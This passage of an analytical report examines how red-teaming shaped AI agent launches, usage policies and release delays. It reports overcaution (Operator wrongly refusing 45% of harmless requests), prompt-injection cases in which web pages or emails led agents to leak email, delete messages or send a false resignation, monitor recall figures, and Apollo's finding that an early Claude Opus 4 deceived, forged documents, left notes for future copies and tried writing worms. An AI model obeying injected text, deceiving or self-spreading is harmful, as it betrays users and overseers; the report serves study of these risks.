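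The limits on OpenAI's browser did not apply to plugins made by other companies. In May 2023, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack in which a web page made ChatGPT use one plugin to read the user's email and another to send the contents out. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working proof of concept he had seen for stealing private data this way. OpenAI's red teamers had reported prompt injection through plugins before the launch, but the company had not prevented this kind of attack.

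Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert on OpenAI's red team, objected more broadly, telling the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

### Operator's refusals, confirmations and watch mode

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It looked at screenshots of web pages and used a cursor and keyboard, so it could fill in forms and place orders, which OpenAI's 2023 browser could not do. Concerns about prompt injection apparently delayed the launch, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder summarised.

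OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes two stages of red teaming. Staff first tested a version without safeguards and were told to step in before it did any real harm. OpenAI added initial protections based on what they found, then gave access to external red teamers in 20 countries. Some of them built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate attacks safely. OpenAI acknowledged that these precautions might have kept testers from finding the worst real-world risks.

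At launch, Operator had three main restrictions:

- It refused some tasks altogether, including banking transactions, share trading and high-stakes decisions. In a test with artificial prompts, it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.
- It asked for confirmation before actions such as buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.
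- On sensitive sites such as email services, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI called this "watch mode".

OpenAI had good reason to require confirmations in Operator even without the threat of attacks. When staff tested a version without safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks, it made 13 mistakes. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

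The red team's influence is clearer in the defences against prompt injection. OpenAI collected 31 attack scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, 62% of them succeeded. Written instructions to resist attacks reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the final model was 23%. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary browsing, because OpenAI had picked scenarios already known to work.

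A separate monitor watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible attack. During one red-teaming session, testers found attacks that the monitor missed, and OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI also cited the red teamers' findings and the limits of their testing as reasons for releasing Operator to only a small group of users at first.

This caution made Operator less useful. On a standard test of harmless requests, it wrongly refused 45%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If the false alarms are spread evenly, the monitor would needlessly interrupt about a tenth of 30-screen tasks.

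In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model behind Operator with one based on its reasoning model o3 and kept the refusals, confirmations and watch mode.

### ChatGPT agent without memory

Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned that prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once.

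Several cybersecurity organisations attacked the agent while OpenAI's own staff did the same, concentrating on ways to steal data. OpenAI withheld the attacks and the specific fixes to avoid giving future attackers a guide.

OpenAI switched off memory for the agent at launch. ChatGPT's memory holds information from a user's earlier conversations, which could include details of an illness or a dispute at work. An agent doesn't need those details to find a restaurant, but a hijacked agent with access to memory could leak them.

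OpenAI's tests support this decision. They measured how often the model itself resisted attacks in its visual browser, without the monitors and other protections around it:

| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, based on red-team scenarios | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
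| Theft of data the agent has to fetch first | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The new agent was better than its predecessor at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at protecting data. It failed a third of the tests in which it would have had to fetch the data before leaking it, while the o3 version of Operator failed a quarter. Removing some of the data was therefore a sensible precaution, because it left the agent with less to leak.

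OpenAI said that red teaming had informed its defences against prompt injection, including the memory restriction, but it did not say that a tester had stolen anything from memory. The red team probably influenced the decision, though OpenAI might have restricted memory anyway.

The agent's terminal had more internet access than the 2023 code interpreter, but OpenAI still limited it to downloading images and certain datasets, such as official government data. OpenAI also kept watch mode and said it might revisit all three restrictions.

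### What OpenAI's newer agents can do

OpenAI doesn't seem to have restored memory to ChatGPT agent. The release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), have only two entries, and neither mentions restoring it. The help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now says the agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced another kind of agent, called "dots", that keeps working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot has a memory and its own cloud computer, and can connect to the user's apps. This is close to the combination that OpenAI avoided in July 2025. The announcement says that users can define what a dot may do on its own, but it cites no test of whether an attacker could steal information from a dot's memory.

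ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser that runs on a remote computer, has also gained abilities in stages. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and that tasks requiring either would stop. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers use the browser on some sites that require a login.

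Operator paused on sensitive sites if the user left the page, but users no longer have to watch. The current version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a task can continue after the user closes the computer, and its examples include comparing plans in a utility account.

OpenAI has kept the confirmations. ChatGPT Work asks before making a payment, confirming a booking or doing anything else that would be hard to reverse. By default, it also asks before visiting a new website. Users type their passwords into a secure form that the model cannot see, and another model checks each login request for signs of phishing. These safeguards are more precise, and probably more useful, than watch mode, which made users watch the screen. But the release note that announced logins contains no attack rates from before or after the change.

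OpenAI has not claimed that it lifted these limits because it had solved the problem. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after an automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injection. The attacker was a language model that OpenAI had trained to devise attacks, try them in a simulation and revise them. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. According to OpenAI, some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

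OpenAI now offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that tightly restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside systems (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). At launch, administrators at organisations such as companies and universities could turn it on for their users.

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic published more about how testing affected access to its browser agent. The agent, Claude for Chrome (later renamed Claude in Chrome), is an extension that lets the model Claude read pages, click and type in the user's own browser. On 26 August 2025, Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan.

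Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports a red-team test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking the user. With the safeguards, Claude recognised the email as a probable phishing attempt, and the overall success rate fell to 11.2%.

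Anthropic ran all these tests in an "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for permission less often. People using the normal mode had another chance to stop an attack if they read the requests before approving them.

The safeguards included new instructions to the model on handling sensitive data. Anthropic was also starting to test classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. Users could choose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked sites offering financial services, adult content and pirated content. It called these categories high-risk but didn't explain each choice. Presumably a hijacked agent could do the most damage on a bank's site, while adult and pirate sites are more likely to contain an attack.

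In another test, Anthropic used four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in parts of a page that people can't see. The safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts, but the smallest number that fits 35.7% is 14, with five successes. If the test was that small, a true failure rate of up to 19% could still have produced zero successful attacks.

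Anthropic explicitly linked the small pilot to the red-team results. It said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wanted to get the attack success rates "much closer to zero". It also wanted to learn from real browsing, which its internal tests could not fully reproduce. Willison gave the company credit for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks.

### What 11.2% means for repeated attacks

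An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt independently has an 11.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.888¹⁰, or about 69.5%. Six attempts would give the attacker slightly better than even odds.

But the attempts probably aren't independent, because the 11.2% is an average over different attacks, and some work much better than others. Suppose one attack in nine always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is still about 11%, but an attacker who picks one at random gains nothing by repeating it ten times.

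In tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attempts helped the attacker much less than the simple calculation, which treats attempts as independent, would predict. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, a level that independent attempts would have reached by the eighth. With safeguards, the attacker still succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

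The 69.5% figure for Claude for Chrome is probably too high for an attacker who keeps repeating similar tricks, but it could be too low for one who studies each failure and changes tactics.

These success rates also cover only attempted attacks, and most web pages contain none. If one task in 10,000 met an attack, a million tasks would include 100 attacks, of which about 11 would succeed. A thousand pilot users who each gave Claude five tasks a day would take 200 days to reach a million tasks, but a million users would take less than a day. A small pilot therefore limits the harm even if the agent is no safer.

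### How Anthropic widened access

Anthropic expanded the pilot tenfold after three weeks. The dates for 2025 come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025):

| Date | Who had access | Test result given for the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% of attacks succeeded |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | None in the release notes |
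| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | About 1% of attacks succeeded in a different test |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | None in the release notes |
| 2026 | General release on all paid plans | 0% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded in a harder test |

For the November expansion, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to be effective and had 100 attempts in each test environment. About 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic said its progress had informed the decision to expand access, but that 1% was still a "meaningful risk". The figure did not cover all use, because subscribers could also choose Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. On the same day, Anthropic began letting Claude carry out a whole plan without further permission once the user had approved it.

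A later test made the November result look much less reassuring. For the general release, Anthropic replaced its original test, in which no attack now succeeded against its newest models, with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without additional safeguards, and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The two tests had different set-ups, but about one in six of the stronger attacks would have got through the defences Anthropic had when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers.

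The evidence for the general release was stronger. On the harder test, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against the newer Claude Opus 5 without additional safeguards. Anthropic then added detectors that scan web content and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. With both in place, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

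With the general release, Anthropic also let Claude approve actions it judges safe instead of asking the user each time, though users can switch this off. Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

Anthropic has lifted its block on financial sites, which Claude can now visit with the user's permission, but it still blocks adult sites and known pirate sites. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still prohibits Claude from trading shares and strongly advises users not to manage their financial accounts with it. Anthropic's tests show that Claude has become harder to hijack in general, but the company did not publish a separate result for financial sites, where a rare failure could cost a user the most.

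### Attack rates in 2026

System cards from 2026 report much lower attack rates than those from the early pilots, though the companies use different tests:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in material an agent reads | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
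| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly from the user. Hidden instructions, which are the threat to an agent's user, succeeded about 75 times as often.

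The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on Anthropic's system card. Gray Swan is an outside security firm, so its test is a useful check on Anthropic's own.

The browser result is impressive, but a system with a true failure rate of about 2% on similar attacks could also show no failures in 129 scenarios. New kinds of attack could succeed more often, as they did against Opus 4.5. Anthropic still tells users that the risk is not zero and recommends using a separate browser profile without access to bank, healthcare or government accounts.

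## When did test results change the written rules for users?

Anthropic's browser agent can now open a bank's website, but a written rule still forbids customers from using it to trade shares. Companies often revise such rules. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries since February 2021, and Anthropic is on the fifth version of its policy since September 2023, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

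There is little evidence that red teaming caused these revisions. The companies mostly attribute them to misuse after launch, customer feedback, regulation or a wish for clearer wording. Testing seems to have influenced how companies enforce their rules more than the rules themselves.

### What a rule can reach that a filter cannot

Suppose a landlord pastes ten rental applications into Claude and asks it to rank them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review the ranking before the landlord acts on it, and requires the landlord to tell the applicants that AI was involved. A written rule can cover these steps after Claude answers, whereas a filter that examines the request and the answer can't detect whether anyone reads the applications or informs the applicants.

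A filter can also block things that the rules allow. Anthropic permits security researchers to attack systems they own, but its cyber safeguards may stop them anyway. The policy therefore states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and researchers can apply for looser safeguards.

A written rule only works if the company notices violations and acts on them, which is hard to test before launch. Ahmad and colleagues point out that OpenAI enforces some policies by monitoring use and acting against accounts, and that pre-launch versions of a system may lack this enforcement. Red teamers can therefore find that a model will rank tenants, but not whether the company would catch a landlord who broke the rules.

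### The uses OpenAI ruled out for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, notes that the company's usage policies prohibited offering legal or health advice and "high risk government decision making", such as decisions in criminal justice and asylum cases. More than 50 outside experts, including specialists in law and healthcare, had tested GPT-4, and their findings may have led to these bans.

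The evidence that test results changed OpenAI's rules is weak. OpenAI had published lists of disallowed uses since at least 2021. In February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, it merged its rules on applications and content and gave more specific guidance on industries it already considered high-risk. Experts had begun testing GPT-4 in August 2022, so they could have influenced that guidance. But OpenAI says its testing focused on stereotypes and demeaning content rather than "allocative harms", meaning unfair decisions about who receives opportunities or resources. A ban on automated asylum decisions mainly addresses allocative harms.

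OpenAI used what it learned before launch to improve enforcement, training classifiers to detect newly identified risks and adding them to its monitoring. This mattered because OpenAI had recently stopped checking developers' applications in advance. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for approval after submitting an application. In November, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications at all and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

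### Anthropic's rules on elections

Since 2023, Anthropic has run Policy Vulnerability Testing, a form of red teaming that looks for ways to break its policy. Testers might ask Claude for voter suppression tactics, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024*. Anthropic says it responds to the findings with measures "such as policy updates, tooling enhancements, and model fine-tuning", then tests again. This general description is good evidence that testing can change the rules, but it can't establish where any particular rule came from.

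The written rules for users did not change when Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024. The feature let Claude operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that, with US elections approaching, the company monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. Anthropic also restricted the creation of online accounts but said it might lift this limit, according to *AI Controls Desktops, Agents Train Algorithms*.

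These were product restrictions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect since that June, already banned political campaigning and automated account creation. The version history Rijo reports shows no new policy between 26 June 2024 and 15 September 2025, so computer use launched under the existing rules.

Since then, Anthropic has loosened its political rules twice:

| Version in force from | Main political uses banned |
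|---|---|
| June 2024 | Promoting any candidate, party, issue or position; lobbying; election misinformation; disrupting elections |
| September 2025 | Deceiving people or disrupting democratic processes; targeting voters or campaigns |
| November 2026 | Deceiving people, suppressing votes or disrupting elections |

Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it had adopted the broad ban because the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown. Users had complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic still considered the risks prominent and cited no test showing that they had fallen.

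The 2026 version dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Campaigns still can't use Claude to deceive voters, but they no longer face a blanket ban on tailoring an honest message to one person. Earlier red teaming gives some reason for caution. GPT-4's testers found that the model could write realistic messages when they gave it personal information about a target, and models have improved greatly since.

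### Cyberattacks and agents

Anthropic's August 2025 update also added a section on cyberattacks. The 2024 policy had covered them in two broad clauses under privacy, one of which banned users from gaining "unauthorized access to computer systems or networks". The new section lists specific offences, such as creating malware and building tools that attack many systems automatically, and allows security testing with the owner's permission. Most of these offences were probably illegal or against the old rules already, so the update mainly made the rules clearer.

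Anthropic justified the section by citing rapid advances in agents and the risks described in its March 2025 report on malicious uses of Claude. The evidence it gave was therefore largely of misuse after launch. For the update as a whole, the company cited user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and its enforcement priorities, but not red teaming.

It also published *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page that gives examples of prohibited uses of agents, such as monitoring people's online activities without notification or consent. The page illustrates the existing policy and does not replace it.

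The usage policy update came 11 days before Anthropic published the red-team results for Claude for Chrome, so staff probably knew about some of those results when they finished the new rules. But those tests mostly measured resistance to prompt injection, and the person who plants the malicious instructions may never have agreed to the policy. A company therefore has to rely mainly on safeguards in the product to stop these attacks.

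### OpenAI's rule on professional advice

In October 2025, OpenAI reworded its rule on legal and medical advice. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the US law firm Baker Donelson, quotes the new ban on "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policies that applied to GPT-4 in 2023 already prohibited offering legal or health advice.

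OpenAI's new wording changed a rule for users without making ChatGPT refuse legal requests. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked, so some lawyers were wrong to celebrate the wording as an outright ban on legal advice.

In its changelog, OpenAI attributes the revision to creating a single set of policies for all its products. Bloomberg Government and Baker Donelson both interpreted it as an attempt to limit the company's liability. That is plausible, since the rule makes the user responsible for involving a professional while the product still gives advice. Neither explanation involves red teaming.

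OpenAI changed the rule again, effective 20 November 2026. It now applies to people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. This is an improvement, because the 2025 wording left it unclear whether a patient who asked ChatGPT about a rash was breaking the rules. The new wording is aimed at companies that sell diagnosis apps with no doctor involved. OpenAI also banned users from implying that the AI has professional credentials.

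A smaller change in the same update may be partly due to tests of agents. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in areas such as housing, employment and medicine. The 2026 version replaces "decisions" with "actions" and mentions transactions and submissions. OpenAI's tests of Operator had already shown that an agent can make mistakes that are hard to undo.

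However, OpenAI published those results 21 months before it announced the new wording. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change only as a clarification and doesn't mention testing. The link between the results and the new wording is an inference, and customers' growing use of agents would explain the change equally well.

### Weapons, fake networks and machines

Anthropic gave fuller reasons for its latest policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company said that most of the changes clarified existing rules and that it had drawn on misuse observed over the past year.

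| Subject | Earlier rule | Rule from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The 2024 policy banned producing, modifying or designing weapons | Also bans software for targeting or fire control, and putting weapons on drones |
| Fake accounts and news sites | Several sections contained relevant bans | A single section bans them, along with planting misleading content for search engines and AI systems to draw on |
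| Machines that Claude controls | The high-risk list had no category for physical actions | A qualified person must be able to watch dangerous equipment and stop it at any time |

Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop software that guides or controls weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Verge. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The company attributes the new wording on both subjects to real misuse.

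Evidence of what customers are trying to do is well suited to writing rules. A red teamer can show that Claude is able to write fire-control software, but not that customers are trying to get it. Red teamers also often work from the existing policy, so their findings tend to show a need for better safeguards rather than new rules.

The new rules for machines look more like a lesson from red teaming. Anthropic tells users to consider prompt injection before they connect Claude to hardware. It also requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, to enforce limits such as those on speed and force, so a hijacked model can't simply make a robot arm exceed them. But engineers would want independent limits on dangerous machinery even if nobody had red-teamed a language model, so the link to red teaming is also an inference.

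### Enforcement on suspicion

Anthropic has also lowered the threshold for acting against users. Its 2025 policy allowed it to restrict or end access if "we learn that you have violated" the rules, but now it needs only to "suspect that you may have". The 2026 version also adds warnings to the list of possible responses.

Some published data suggest why warnings are useful. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found that about 0.002% of them, or about five, broke its election rules. A classifier that caught all five but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others would produce about 250 false alarms. Only about 2% of the users it flagged would have broken the rules, so banning them all would be unfair. A company can reduce the problem by having people review the flags, and a mistaken warning does much less damage than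 a mistaken ban. OpenAI, which uses both reviewers and automated systems to find misuse, also lets users appeal.

The 0.002% figure suggests that obvious election abuse is rare on Claude, but it is based on only about five cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.001% to nearly 0.005%. The analysis could also miss violations that look innocent. Someone who asks for five friendly comments about a school board candidate may be a volunteer looking for ideas, or may plan to post them from five fake accounts.

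Counts of enforcement actions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported about 100 election-related actions worldwide over the year of the 2024 elections, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators. The company therefore enforced its rules at least sometimes, but readers can't tell from the count what share of violators it caught.

For example, a service with a million conversations a day and a violation rate of 0.002% would have about 7,300 violating conversations a year. A hundred actions would cover most of them if a few accounts committed nearly all the abuse, but very few if each conversation came from a different person. The comparison is only illustrative, because Anthropic's rules were broader in 2024 and usage has changed since. A doubling in actions the next year could mean more abuse, better detection or stricter staff. Banned users may also return with new accounts,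 which Anthropic prohibits but has to detect.

For many high-risk uses, Anthropic would need evidence from outside its own systems. It can count the conversations in which Claude ranks job applicants, but it would have to ask the employer whether a qualified person reviewed each ranking, and perhaps ask the applicants whether anyone told them about the AI.

OpenAI's policies ban "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans unauthorised attempts to bypass its safeguards. These rules give the companies grounds to act against attackers who pose as researchers, but independent researchers who test safeguards without permission also risk losing access.

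## When have test results delayed or cancelled a release?

Companies rarely used to hold back a finished product because of test results. A 2024 survey of red-teaming exercises found none that had stopped a release. But in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor in two internal safety tests. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which still had one of the two faults.

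Test results contributed to some delays, though companies often had other reasons to wait. GPT-4's image input and Microsoft's Recall were clearly safer by the time they were released. The other delays mostly gave companies or outsiders more time to study products that hardly changed.

| Product | Announced or due | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | Almost nine months |
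| GPT-4's image input | 14 March 2023 | 25 September 2023 | Six months |
| Recall | 18 June 2024 | 25 April 2025 | Ten months |
| Deep research in the API | 2 February 2025 (in ChatGPT only) | 26 June 2025 | Almost five months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Week of 14 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | About three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4 | No public date | 22 May 2025 | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Not released | Cancelled |

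### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of writing in a similar style. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only the smallest of four versions at first. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. OpenAI based this staged release on its own experience with the model and on guesses about misuse, not on a red-teaming campaign like those it ran later.

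Researchers learned more about the model in those nine months, though the model did not change. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different-sized versions out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest version 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

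When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though this can't show that the staged release had worked. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized version in August.

### Faces in GPT-4's image input

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it showed that the model could answer questions about pictures. At first, the only partner that could use this ability was Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people by describing what is in front of them.

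One problem was that GPT-4 could recognise some people from their faces. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, told the New York Times in July 2023 that the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. A tool that could identify anyone would let a user photograph a stranger on a train and find out who she was. It could also break the law in places such as Illinois, where companies need consent before using biometric data.

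By September, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests to identify people in photographs. It tested the model on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and, to represent private individuals, its own employees. According to the system card for GPT-4V, the version with image input, the model refused more than 98% of such requests, and its rate of correct identifications fell to zero.

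The refusal rate and the accuracy of the remaining answers both matter. A stalker could still use a model that refuses 98% of requests but answers the rest correctly, by trying several photographs. A model that never gives the right name is useless to a stalker, but an occasional wrong name can still hurt someone, for example if a user asks who is in a picture of a robbery.

The refusals made the product less useful to the people who had tested it longest. Blind users had told Be My Eyes that they wanted to know about the faces of people they met or saw on social media. The new rule denied them information that sighted people get by looking, such as which president is in a newspaper photograph.

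The delay measurably improved the model in one area, but other faults remained at launch. Red teamers found that the model gave inconsistent answers about medical scans, and OpenAI warned that it was not fit for any medical purpose.

The concern about faces may not have caused the whole delay. Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, wrote that OpenAI could not offer image input to everyone until it had more graphics processors. OpenAI might have needed much of the six months even if GPT-4 had been unable to recognise people.

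### Microsoft's Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a picture of the user's screen every few seconds and makes the pictures searchable. Someone who remembers seeing a blue sofa online last week can type "blue sofa" and find the page. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to release it with a new range of laptops on 18 June.

Outside researchers got the software running before then, without an invitation from Microsoft. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that Recall extracted the text from each picture and stored it in an ordinary database in the user's own folder. Windows encrypted the disk, but this protected the database only until the user logged in. After that, any malicious program running under the user's account could copy months of messages, bank details and web pages. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall,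 a tool that did this automatically.

Microsoft responded on 7 June by making Recall optional and requiring users to prove their identity with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN before searching it. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the launch and said it would test the feature with volunteers first.

The changes closely matched the researchers' findings, and Microsoft announced them within days, so the findings very likely caused the delay. Political pressure probably contributed. A US government review board had criticised Microsoft's security culture that April, and the company's president, Brad Smith, testified about it to Congress on the day Microsoft postponed Recall.

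The version of Recall that Microsoft released to the public in April 2025 was much better protected. It was off unless the user turned it on, and users could remove it. It encrypted the pictures and processed them in an isolated part of the computer's memory that ordinary programs could not read. Microsoft also added a filter meant to leave out passwords, card numbers and identity numbers.

The filter was less reliable than the encryption. When Tom's Hardware tried a preview in December 2024, Recall still saved a credit card number typed into a text file and a social security number entered in a loan application. The changes also didn't satisfy the messaging service Signal, which began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default in May 2025 because Recall could record a person's messages on a friend's computer even if that person never used it.

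Recall's delay shows the clearest link between a fault and its repair of any of these delays. It also reflects badly on Microsoft's earlier testing, because an unencrypted database is a conventional security flaw that a competent reviewer could have found without knowing anything about language models.

### Deep research and persuasion

Deep research is an agent that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT's most expensive tier in February 2025. In the first version of the model's system card, the company said it was not offering the model to developers through its API while it reconsidered how to measure the risk of AI persuasion.

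OpenAI's tests gave some reason for concern. According to TechCrunch, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier releases at writing persuasive arguments, though it did not beat the human baseline, and at persuading another model to make a payment. But OpenAI thought the model was too slow and expensive to be well suited to mass disinformation.

After TechCrunch reported the restriction, OpenAI said the system card had been wrong and changed it to say that its work on persuasion was separate from its plans for the API. The original sentence may have been a drafting mistake, or OpenAI may have regretted giving developers a safety reason for the wait. Either way, the withdrawn explanation is weak evidence that the tests caused the wait.

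OpenAI opened deep research to developers in June, after it had stopped treating persuasion as a risk that could block a release. In April it had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tracks and the safeguards they require. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave.

The model therefore did not have to become less persuasive to reach the API. OpenAI's decision can reasonably be defended, since persuasion is hard to measure and a good legal brief is persuasive too. But in the four months between the system card and the API release, OpenAI changed what it considered a serious risk, with no measured reduction in the risk itself.

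### OpenAI's open-weight model

Altman announced on 11 July 2025 that OpenAI would postpone gpt-oss, the open-weight model it had planned to release the following week. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and pointed out that it could not take the weights back once they were public.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, which is a strong reason to test it longer than other models. If users find a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT, OpenAI can change the model that night. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, remove its refusals by training it further, and share the result.

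*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do what a determined attacker would do with gpt-oss. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, using competition-style exercises. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both subjects. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance what people could already do with such models.

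These results supported the release but did not make the model safer. The outside assessors' recommendations had led to changes in the tests but not in the product. OpenAI mentioned safety work without naming a finding that had caused the delay, as it had when it delayed GPT-4o's voice mode by a month. It is unclear how much of the testing took place in those three weeks. OpenAI had already postponed the model once, in June, and Altman attributed that delay to an unexpected research result.

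Delaying the release of a model can still be worthwhile if the company cannot recall it afterwards. If the tests had found that an attacker could turn gpt-oss into a competent assistant for making a virus, OpenAI could have cancelled the release.

### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to deploy it, even internally. That recommendation went further than those of most outside testers.

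Apollo tested how the model behaved when given goals that conflicted with its developers' wishes. The early version deceived people more often than any other model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and its test scenarios were more extreme than ordinary use.

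Anthropic published the advice in its system card in May 2025. The company said it had already noticed that the early version followed harmful instructions too readily, and that this explained most of Apollo's findings. It traced part of the problem to a set of training examples it had accidentally left out. Anthropic judged that the final model, after further training, deceived people about as often as other leading models.

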